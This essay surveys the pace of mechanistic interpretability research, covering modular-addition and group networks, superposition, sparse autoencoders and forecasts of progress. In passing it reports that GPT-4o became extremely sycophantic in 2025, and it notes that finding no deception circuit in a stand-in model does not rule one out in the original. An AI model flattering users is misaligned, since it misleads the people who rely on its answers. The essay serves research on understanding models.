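Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two can be combined into another one in the set and each can be undone (along with some technical conditions). The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅. A network can learn to take two of these rearrangements and predict the result of doing one after the other.

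Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn every such group by one method. The network represents each operation as a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is largest when $c$ is the correct result. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case. In a network trained on S₅, two such scores explained 85% of the variance in the outputs. Which matrices a network used depended on its random start.

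Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial one-number case. They argued that neurons track membership in cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. (A plot in the original grokking paper had already shown clusters of this kind.)

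Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to a number that depends on the second. The two cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset, so any other total, positive or negative, means that it doesn't belong. But ReLU discards the negative totals. If this account is right, a function that keeps the size of negative totals should work better, which the matrix account doesn't predict. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in already trained networks, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

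### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully worked out how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For S₅, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange just as the operations rearrange five objects. Neurons built from such a set show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

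A third plausible explanation wouldn't have settled much by itself, so they turned each explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced this method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The method builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's lead could differ from the ideal one. If the ideal lead is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

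Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy, so a useful explanation has to guarantee a high minimum accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues tested two explanations this way on 100 networks trained on S₅. The minimum accuracy guaranteed by the coset explanation was 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the calculation took about a third as long as checking every pair.

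The 0% guarantee doesn't refute the coset account, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a proof. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, since a proof can't be both tight and quick by accident. Ordinary interventions turned out to be weaker evidence than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as the original ones.

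The proofs also exposed gaps in the new explanation. It gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, and many of these differed from it in ways the team could identify. For larger networks, the main obstacle may be small errors with no pattern, because a proof has to allow for the largest possible effect of each one, and these effects add up.

### What later work revised

In 2025, two papers from overlapping teams revised the middle steps of the original explanation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that first-layer neurons receive one wave for $a$ plus one wave for $b$, a simpler input than Nanda and colleagues had thought. They argue that Clocks, Pizzas and cosets all follow the same strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder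 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza networks. They found that the inputs to the first-layer neurons formed the same disc in both, and concluded that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The networks still encode the input numbers as angles and their scores still peak at the right answer, so Nanda and colleagues' ablation results hold. But the Clock requires the attention layer to multiply the waves, and apparently it doesn't, so the neurons have to.

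*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons in a simple two-layer network perform modular addition together. Each neuron carries one frequency and gives a noisy answer. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. A neuron usually ends up with the frequency that was strongest and best aligned in its random starting weights.

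Two other recent papers broadly support this explanation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.4% of answers right. Idealized networks built from the waves inside them got 95.8% right, so the algorithm was there in rough form. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network learned to add numbers shown as pictures, using the same trigonometric identities.

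*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports an exception. It trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on arithmetic with moduli up to 10, and the number embeddings did not form the expected circle. Researchers also still can't fully explain why training finds waves, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026).

Only the core of the puzzle was explained within about a year. By early 2023, researchers knew that these networks add using waves of a few frequencies, and that finding has held up through repeated attempts to correct the rest of the explanation. The middle step took until about 2025 to explain, and why training finds this solution is still partly open.

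### Why it went quickly

The network had only 512 neurons to examine. The mathematics of the task was also known, so researchers could use Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, to identify which directions to look at. They never had to train a dictionary and wonder whether its entries were real. They also had an exact test of success, because they could run every possible input and knew every correct answer.

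Finally, training was easy to repeat. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ alone. Repetition matters even for networks this small. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, 49 of 300 runs switched between grokking and not grokking, although the overall rate of grokking stayed about the same. Three striking effects that Ootani had seen in single runs disappeared with more runs.

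The slow puzzles each lack some of these advantages. The toy models of superposition had all four, and researchers got clear answers from them quickly. The unsolved part of the superposition puzzle concerns large language models, where nobody has a list of the true features or can try every input. Research on dark matter and on how to divide up a network has the same problem. Retraining a sparse autoencoder takes fairly little compute, but no known mathematics specifies what the right dictionary would contain, so there is no exact test of whether a new one is better. Anyone labelling the neurons of a large model also has no correct labels to check against, and can't retrain the model a hundred times to see which labels recur.

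Branch specialization differs from the other puzzles because InceptionV1 is small enough to retrain. No theory predicts where the curve neurons should end up, and researchers never took up the puzzle as steadily as they did modular addition.

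## Why the slow puzzles were slow

Neglect can explain why branch specialization is still open, but many people have worked on the other slow puzzles. The table shows roughly when each of the six cases reached the main stages.

| Puzzle | Noticed | Hypothesis | Main tool | First serious independent test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why neurons respond to unrelated things | 2015 | Superposition (2020) | Toy models (2022), SAEs (2023) | 2024, in small networks | Clear in toy models, unmeasured in large ones |
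| Whether single neurons are readable | 2017 | Neurons extend to related things (2021) | Tracing circuits through neurons (2026) | 2026 | Neurons useful for circuits, share that is readable disputed |
| Why related neurons share a branch | 2012 | Feedback loop in training (2021) | Retraining and disabling branches (2021) | 2021, in a small network | Open and little studied |
| What SAEs leave unexplained | 2024 | Missing features plus errors from the SAE itself (2024) | Predicting the error from the activation (2024) | 2025 | Partly explained |
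| Which parts to divide a network into | 2023 | Sparsity pressure splits and merges features (2024) | Comparing dictionaries (2025) | 2025 | No agreed set of parts |
| How small networks add | 2022 | Rotation (2023) | Fourier analysis (2023) | 2023 | Core explained, training partly open |

Some of these dates are debatable. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) traces the idea of superposition to 2016 and its use as an explanation for polysemantic neurons to 2018. It is also too early to call two of the puzzles unusually slow, because researchers have known about feature splitting for only three years and about the structure in SAE errors for only two.

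The cases differ most in how soon outsiders tested the explanation. Another team published a rival account of modular addition five months after the first full one. The original reading of the car circuit in *Zoom In* went without a detailed challenge for six years, until Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit, published one.

### No answer key

Researchers lack known correct answers for every slow puzzle except branch specialization, where anyone can count the neurons in each branch and retrain the network to see whether they end up in the same branch.

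Barez and colleagues suggest building tests with known answers, such as artificial tasks for which researchers have planted the circuits. They leave open whether an explanation of a real network can be objectively correct. If a researcher calls a neuron a "borzoi detector", the label partly reflects their choice of concept and level of detail.

Modular addition shows that knowing every correct output is not enough to verify an explanation of the mechanism. Researchers could check every sum and still misdescribed the middle of the computation until 2025. At least anyone who suspected a mistake could check easily.

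When results are hard to check, researchers can easily find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the standard analysis involved testing many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

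The same arithmetic applies to neurons. If an irrelevant neuron has one chance in 1,000 of looking like a detector for some concept, a model with 300,000 irrelevant neurons will have about 300 that look like one. *The Dead Salmons* reports that SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by running every method on a random network too, and some already do.

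### Scores that replaced the question

When researchers can't measure what they want to know, they measure a proxy. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers compare reconstruction error and sparsity, while circuit researchers compare faithfulness and the compute required, so Barez and colleagues find it hard to say whose method has improved more. The scores can also mislead within a single line of research. For example, an SAE with the wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations better than one with the right dictionary.

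A score can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that SAE papers report the damage to a model's loss on a linear scale, on which a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. To see why it isn't, suppose that loss falls with training compute $C$ according to an invented but typical curve:

$$L(C) = 1.2 + k\,C^{-0.15}$$

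More compute can remove only the part of the loss above 1.2. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 increases that part from 0.3 to 0.8, which is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of (0.8/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 690. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting it by a factor of only 2.6. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

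In the replies, Neel Nanda largely agreed and wrote that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an SAE's quality. So people close to the work knew about the problem in 2024, but two years later most papers still reported total reconstruction error.

Proxies explain much of the delay in solving the two SAE puzzles, and they also affected the polysemanticity puzzle, though less directly. Sharkey describes dictionary learning as the solution that ended the field's first crisis, but it let researchers work around polysemantic neurons without finding out why they exist. Once the workaround was popular, explaining why cats and cars share a neuron must have seemed less urgent than training a better SAE.

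The scores in the modular addition research did less harm because researchers derived them from the explanation. Nanda and colleagues measured what happened when they removed particular frequencies, and a wrong explanation would have led them to remove the wrong ones. Branch specialization never had a popular score to distract researchers.

### The circuit with no successor

Cammarata and Chris Olah found the car circuit in 2019. Cammarata says he never saw another like it, and he knows of no second published example. This is surprising because if networks generally use superposition when they run short of neurons, InceptionV1 should contain many such circuits, and its weights were public the whole time.

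A second circuit may exist even though none has been found. Researchers had less reason to look for one after 2022, because the toy models provided better evidence for superposition. But a modest search in 2020 or 2021 could have produced several more examples or an early reason for doubt.

The field valued single examples for an understandable reason. According to Sharkey, some deep learning researchers once doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so documenting some was a contribution. He compares this to neuroscience, where the 2005 discovery of a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston counted as a result in itself. A single example can show that something exists, but researchers also used the car circuit to support a general claim about how networks store features.

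Vivid examples matter much less in the other cases. The work on SAE errors used averages over hundreds of SAEs from the beginning. The explanation of modular addition at first rested mainly on one network, but other groups could train their own quickly and soon did.

### Tools with blind spots

An SAE or transcoder stands in for the original model, but two models can produce the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues point out that this limits safety checks, because failing to find a deception circuit in the stand-in doesn't show that the original model has none.

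This explains part of the delay over how to divide up a network. A latent for words starting with "S" looks fine until somebody checks words like "short" and finds that it doesn't fire on them. This may also explain the cat-and-car neuron, if the old visualization method added the fur, as Cammarata's account implies. Researchers also made neurons look far worse at explaining circuits than they are, because they tested the residual stream's coordinates and called them neurons.

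Researchers noticed SAE error early because the total is easy to measure, but they still have no good way to count the features that are too rare for a dictionary to learn. In modular addition, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues could delete everything outside their explanation and see that the network still worked.

### A moving target and a small field

Researchers began with image classifiers and then mostly moved to transformers, often leaving their original questions unanswered. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale studies of superposition in modern image networks are still limited. Questions about branch specialization were also left unanswered when designers stopped building networks with branches.

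Mixture-of-experts models have since made some of the standard experiments harder. If a researcher patches an activation in one layer, later routers may choose different experts, so the researcher has to separate the patch's direct effect from the effect of the rerouting. There can also be far too many routes to test individually. A router that picks two of eight experts has 28 possible combinations at each layer, while one that picks eight of 256 has about 410 trillion.

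But new network designs can't explain why puzzles about InceptionV1 stayed open, since that network hasn't changed. New designs have also made networks easier to understand at times. Cammarata credits ordinary architecture improvements with making the late layers of image classifiers readable.

The field was small and is growing quickly. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop. Submissions to the series rose from 143 to 320 to 801 in two years. A 2025 count of AI safety organisations included only about 120 full-time staff at groups classed as working mainly on interpretability, although it missed many academics and some company teams.

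A shortage of people is a good explanation for the slow progress on branch specialization but a poor one for the other puzzles. SAEs attracted a great deal of effort, yet the two puzzles about them are still open, while a few small teams worked out modular addition. Shortages could become a more important cause of delay, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems with direct practical value, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

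Researchers may also have neglected earlier work. Perhaps as early as 1998, neuroscientists had reported neurons with "mixed selectivity", their term for much the same thing as polysemanticity. One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* complains that the field ignores older research on explaining machine learning models and repeats its mistakes. Sharkey estimates that knowing the neuroscience would have saved some time, but not a huge amount.

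### No paradigm, or the wrong one?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared theories, methods and standards that let scientists get on with solving puzzles. People often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it doesn't have these yet. If they are right, we should expect slow progress, because researchers are still collecting facts without agreeing on what the facts are for.

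Sharkey thinks the field has had a paradigm all along, taken from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind as a network of simple units. The idea that a representation can spread across many neurons comes from these sources, as do many of the field's methods. Researchers who look for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did with animals' visual neurons in 1959.

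According to Sharkey, the field has gone through two waves within this paradigm. Until about 2021, researchers studied neurons, and polysemantic neurons were the anomaly they couldn't handle. Since 2022 they have mostly studied dictionary latents, which have produced their own anomalies. Nobody can satisfactorily explain what a feature is or why features have the geometry they do, and the partial solutions for features that span several layers or branches don't fit together. Sharkey thought in 2025 that this second wave had entered a crisis, especially after DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes.

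He suggests that decomposing the weights, which his own team works on, could lead to a third wave. This approach would start from mechanisms and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular one. He also argues that no mechanism can go missing, because the pieces have to add up to the original weights. A commenter objected that researchers might end up with many pieces they can explain and one big piece they can't. This seems right to me, because the pieces can add up to the original weights even if nobody understands one of them.

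Another commenter, Adam Shai, thinks the right framework is missing altogether. Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's argument, replacing "parameter" with "activation", to show that it could support the approach Sharkey wants to replace. Sharkey replied that weight decomposition naturally resembles the methods it is meant to fix, and that he hadn't called it a new paradigm. He expects the right ideas to be closer to current ones than Shai does. Neither is happy with the present concepts, and Sharkey doubts that the label should affect what anyone works on.

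*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) gives a more specific diagnosis, arguing that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. The paper starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive training, but the picture's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit. For example, if two groups of neurons work together on one task and separately on another, they could be one competitor or two. The author had treated such questions as details to settle later, and now thinks they are the main problem.

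That describes the puzzle about a network's parts well, since researchers can't find the correct parts without knowing what would make them correct. But progress doesn't always require a shared definition. The dispute over matrices and cosets moved forward once researchers turned the rival explanations into proofs.

Some sceptics think that better concepts won't help because capable networks are too complicated to understand. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Shai argues that researchers have had these nearly ideal experimental subjects for years and still haven't got very far, which is weak evidence that the current approach is wrong. I find Shai's explanation for the slow progress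 more persuasive, but it gives us no reason to stop trying.

Potts also answers the objection that the field never improves models. He mentions a 2013 study that used a visualization method to design a better image classifier, and newer language-model designs inspired by research on attention heads. His broad definition of interpretability includes informal analysis by people who were just trying to improve a model, which makes his claim easier to defend but less relevant to the slow puzzles. He concedes the sceptics' main point on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of its circuits played a part.

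### Perhaps this is a normal pace

Researchers proposed the circuits programme only in 2020, and six years isn't long for a science. Neuroscience has been much slower. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A team didn't publish a broad map of how signals pass between those neurons until 2023. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some of them travel outside the wired connections.

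Brain imaging was also slow to fix the false positives that the dead salmon experiment exposed. Seven years later, researchers showed that widely used procedures still produced too many. A 2020 study found that different teams could reach different results from the same data and question. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) reports that many complex behaviours still resist mechanistic explanation and may require a new concept of understanding.

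This comparison makes the delays look less strange, but it is imperfect. The worm's wiring diagram left out much of what biologists needed, such as how strongly one neuron affects another, while interpretability researchers have every weight and can rerun the network as often as they like. A 2017 study suggests that good access isn't enough. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They found transistors that one video game needed and another didn't, but this told them little about how the chip works. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) uses this example to argue that experiments on neural networks may also fail because researchers lack the concepts to interpret them.

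The field's youth also can't explain why some puzzles took longer than others. Modular addition and superposition belong to the same field, but researchers confirmed the main idea of one of them within about a year.

### What more people could fix

More work would help most with puzzles that are unsolved because of neglect or thin evidence. Researchers could swap the filter sizes in InceptionV1, look systematically for a second car circuit, or repeat old experiments on each new architecture, all without a new theory. They could also report SAE damage in terms of lost training compute, although Nanda warns that the right scaling curve for the conversion is usually hard to find.

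Blind spots need a new kind of test, because a larger team using the same tool would miss the same things. Barez and colleagues propose training stand-in models so that intervening on one of their features has the same effect as the matching intervention on the original. They would also like a theorem that proves a limit on how much a stand-in's internal computation can differ from the original's when its reconstruction error is small. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism in the stand-in would then be some evidence about the original, whereas a lower error without the theorem is only weakly reassuring.

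The puzzle about a network's parts probably needs a new idea. Researchers can train more dictionaries and measure how much they differ, but they would still have to decide what makes one way of dividing the network better than another. Superposition in large models falls between the puzzles that need a new idea and those that need only more work. Researchers could use existing methods to widen layers and count how often features share neurons, but the count will depend on what they accept as a feature.

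## What rate of progress the histories support

The histories so far give some evidence of how often new ideas solve these puzzles, although nobody can schedule such an idea. A simple way to estimate the rate is to divide the number of solved puzzles by the total time that all the puzzles, solved and unsolved, have spent open. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate, and it mostly shows how little we can conclude from a handful of cases.

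### One resolution in 19 puzzle-years

Each puzzle's duration runs from the date researchers named it to the date they resolved it, or to December 2026 if it is still open. The duration starts at naming because it is often unclear when somebody first noticed the puzzle.

| Puzzle | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why neurons respond to unrelated things | March 2020 | Still open | 6.7 |
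| Why related neurons share a branch | April 2021 | Still open | 5.7 |
| Which parts to divide a network into | October 2023 | Still open | 3.2 |
| What SAEs leave unexplained | July 2024 | Still open | 2.4 |
| How small networks add | January 2022 | January 2023 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 19.0 |

The table leaves out the question of whether single neurons are readable. That question is mostly the same as the polysemanticity puzzle, so including both would count the same years twice.

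Averaging only the solved puzzles would suggest that a puzzle takes one year, which is absurd when four others have been open for longer. The open ones are evidence too, because a solution could have come in any of those years and didn't. Medical researchers handle unfinished cases like these by adding up everyone's time under observation. Here that gives 19 puzzle-years and one resolution, so the estimated rate is

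$$\lambda = \frac{1}{19.0} \approx 0.053 \text{ per puzzle-year}$$

To turn the rate into a forecast, suppose that an open puzzle is equally likely to be solved in any year, however long it has been open. The chance that researchers solve it within $t$ years is then

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The chance that researchers solve a given puzzle within two years is 1 − e^(−0.105), or about 10%. If the four open puzzles are independent, there is a 34% chance that researchers solve at least one of them in that time, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance that they solve all four.

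One event is very little to base a rate on. Suppose the true rate would produce an average of μ resolutions in 19 puzzle-years, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of at least one resolution is 1 − e^(−μ), which is only 2.5% when μ is 0.025. The probability of at most one is (1 + μ)e^(−μ), which falls to 2.5% when μ is 5.57. The exact 95% interval for μ is therefore 0.025 to 5.57.

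| | Expected resolutions in 19 puzzle-years | Chance of solving a given puzzle in two years | Time until the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.025 | 0.3% | 520 years |
| Best estimate | 1 | 10% | 13 years |
| High end | 5.57 | 44% | 2.4 years |

The data are therefore compatible with puzzles that usually take a couple of years and with puzzles that usually take centuries.

### Choices that change the answer

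The interval covers only chance. It doesn't cover the choice of cases or dates, which also matters a lot:

| Change to the count | Resolutions and puzzle-years | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 19.0 | 10% |
| Start when somebody first noticed each puzzle | 1 in about 32 | 6% |
| Treat the readability of neurons as a separate puzzle, also named in 2020 | 1 in 25.7 | 7% |
| Say that modular addition was resolved only in 2025 | 1 in about 21.5 | 9% |
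| Say that the polysemanticity puzzle dissolved in late 2026 | 2 in about 19 | 19% |
| Add three forgotten puzzles, each solved in a year | 4 in 22.0 | 30% |
| Leave out modular addition | 0 in 18.0 | 0% |

Selection bias is probably the largest problem in estimating a rate of progress from these histories. Four of the puzzles were included because they are still open, and people stop discussing a puzzle soon after solving it. Induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen, might be a success that these histories leave out. Barez and colleagues use them as a worked example of several methods. But Neel Nanda's 2022 list of open problems includes the question of why models have so many of them, so even this puzzle isn't entirely solved.

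Modular addition has the opposite bias, because this report includes it as an example of a quick success. Without it, there are no resolutions. That doesn't justify an estimate of zero, because even if each puzzle had roughly a one-in-six chance of being resolved per year, 18 puzzle-years would pass without a resolution about 5% of the time. At that rate, each open puzzle would have a 28% chance of being resolved in the next two years.

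The starting dates are also debatable. Sharkey and colleagues cite observations of polysemantic neurons from 2015 to 2017, but also a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton that suggested a network's representations need not line up with single units. If we counted from 1981, the polysemanticity puzzle alone would contribute 45 years, and the two-year chance would fall to about 3%.

A puzzle can also disappear when its premise turns out to be wrong. The introductory site AISafety.info explains that the cat-and-car neuron can't be detecting something like sleekness, because it would then respond to snakes and ferrets, and researchers had found only cats and cars. That test was sensible, but it ruled out only the shared properties that somebody had thought of. If Cammarata is right that the neuron detects a V shape, it was never detecting two unrelated features. Showing that a premise is wrong is progress,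 but a rate that counts it as a solution no longer measures how often researchers find explanations.

Someone counting in July 2024 could reasonably have said the polysemanticity puzzle was solved in October 2023, when SAEs first seemed to work. That would have meant two solved puzzles in about 8.6 puzzle-years, which implies a 37% chance of solving any other given puzzle within two years. The present estimate is lower partly because researchers have since examined the supposed solution more closely, and the estimate could fall again if they find a flaw in the core account of modular addition.

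The cases aren't independent either. Three of the four open puzzles depend on what a feature is, so one good theory could resolve all three and one shared mistake could delay them all. The five cases therefore provide less information than five unrelated ones would, and the interval above is too narrow.

Finally, the field has grown, so a puzzle-year in 2021 involved far fewer researchers than one in 2026. If more researchers help, a rate based on calendar time should underestimate future progress. But about 13.4 of the 19 puzzle-years came after January 2023, when the field was larger, and no puzzle was resolved in that time. This is weak evidence that growth hasn't helped, because even at the average rate we would expect only 0.7 resolutions.

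### A larger sample from mathematics

Mathematics has a much longer record of open problems. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group then estimated the fraction of conjectures still open at each age, using a method that includes the unsolved ones. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely.

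At this rate, a conjecture has about a 1.2% chance of being settled in any two years, roughly an eighth of the estimate for interpretability puzzles. The difference may not be real, since 117 years is well inside the range of 2.4 to 520 years. The close fit gives some support to the assumption that the yearly chance is constant, at least for mathematics before AI.

Bergal lists several familiar biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and a conjecture may be famous because it was unusually hard. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few cases. A more basic difference is that mathematicians know what would settle a conjecture, because it is a precise statement, while nobody yet knows what would settle the question of the right way to divide up a network.

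In 2026, AI made even the historical record of mathematics a poor guide to how quickly its problems get solved. In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed an answer to the unit-distance problem of how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved his conjecture with an infinite family of examples that beat the best known arrangements. Based on the historical curve, the conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any particular year.

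Within days of that success, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI systems had also solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof. A few years earlier, using machine learning to do mathematics had been a niche interest.

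A constant yearly chance of solving a problem can fit centuries of data and then fail within months because the people or machines doing the work have changed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had expected computers to revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". He has now twice seen GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

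The interpretability rate could jump in the same way, since the 19 puzzle-years mostly predate these systems. The jump might be smaller, though, because mathematicians can check a proof whatever its origin, while an AI system that proposed the "true" features of a language model would have no known correct answer to compare them against. The successes in mathematics are a good reason to distrust the low end of the estimate, but we can't use them to calculate a replacement.

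### Forecasts that have come due

Predictions by people in the field can also be checked against its progress. In 2023, Chris Olah said he was now very optimistic about superposition and considered it "primarily an engineering problem", hard but with less fundamental risk. He gave no date or probability, so scoring his prediction is partly a matter of judgement.

He was right about the engineering. Eight months after Anthropic used SAEs on a one-layer transformer, Templeton and colleagues used them on Claude 3 Sonnet. But he looks mostly wrong about the fundamental risk, because researchers have since found an error floor that larger dictionaries don't seem to remove, latents with unexpected gaps, and no unique set of parts. Better engineering might still fix some of these problems, but nobody knows which ones.

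In his July 2024 notes, Olah described the progress on superposition as very significant and listed five further hurdles, which he hoped researchers could tackle in parallel. He also worried there about "dark matter", the features too rare to find. This is a fundamental risk, at least for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features.

Some outsiders were much more optimistic. A comment on MIT researcher Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) quotes a policy memo, apparently from the venture capital firm a16z, which claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue" of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought that how Anthropic presented its results had contributed to such misconceptions. Several commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done.

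Casper had made more precise forecasts. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which turned out to be *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and later that month he recorded what had happened. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them with their probabilities:

| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
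| Have people judge whether latents look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its latents and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Use an SAE to remove abilities that its training data didn't exercise | 20% | No |
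| Detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Train a model against disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a bug that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had picked to suit the latents | 5% | No |

Of the events Casper forecast, all those he considered likely happened, and none of the others did. His Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.022. The score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

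Casper also scored the paper. It gained 1 − *p* for each thing it did and lost *p* for each thing it didn't do. The total was 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74, which equals the three successes minus the 3.74 implied by his probabilities. He concluded that the paper had underperformed, and he began to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did.

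The score doesn't support that strong a conclusion. If the seven less likely results were independent, Casper's probabilities gave a 33% chance that none of them would happen. Many of the predictions also depended on what Anthropic chose to try. One commenter pointed out that knowing whether SAEs work on large models is valuable in itself, and that independent researchers can't run that experiment.

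His criticism of the evidence is stronger. The steering results counted as a demonstration of a useful type of task, but the team chose its edits after looking at the latents and didn't compare steering with other ways of changing a model. He wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of edits and see whether SAEs could compete with other methods.

The Manifold market was a bet on whether researchers across the field would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within another year, by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" after its creator invited counterarguments, though nobody published a careful audit of each item. Casper's forecasts were more accurate than Olah's, but they were also easier, because Casper was predicting the contents of one paper a few weeks ahead, while Olah was judging how hard a whole problem would be.

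### How many listed problems have closed

The field's lists of open problems should give a larger sample. The best known is Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2022, whose full table on the website Coda actually has 339 entries. They range from beginner exercises to ambitious projects that someone would first have to define.

By July 2023, only 12 entries listed any existing work, according to Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Its few traders expected the share to reach about 23% by the start of 2025. A September 2025 copy of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists existing work for about 19 of the first 98 entries:

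| Part of the list | Entries | Entries with existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Very small language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 |
| Networks trained on algorithmic problems | 33 | About 11 |
| Toy models of superposition (first four entries only) | 4 | 2 |

A problem can be listed with "existing work" and still be unsolved. One entry links to a paper that "may tackle" the problem, and another links to a class project described as a partial solution. But the spreadsheet depends on people reporting their work, so it probably misses some. The 19% is best read as a rough measure of activity, and the share of problems actually solved is lower unless a lot of work is missing.

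The differences between the parts of the list are more informative. Algorithmic problems, such as sorting or addition, have known answers, and people recorded work on about a third of them. That fits the history of modular addition. But such problems are also popular with beginners, so the difference may partly reflect who used the list.

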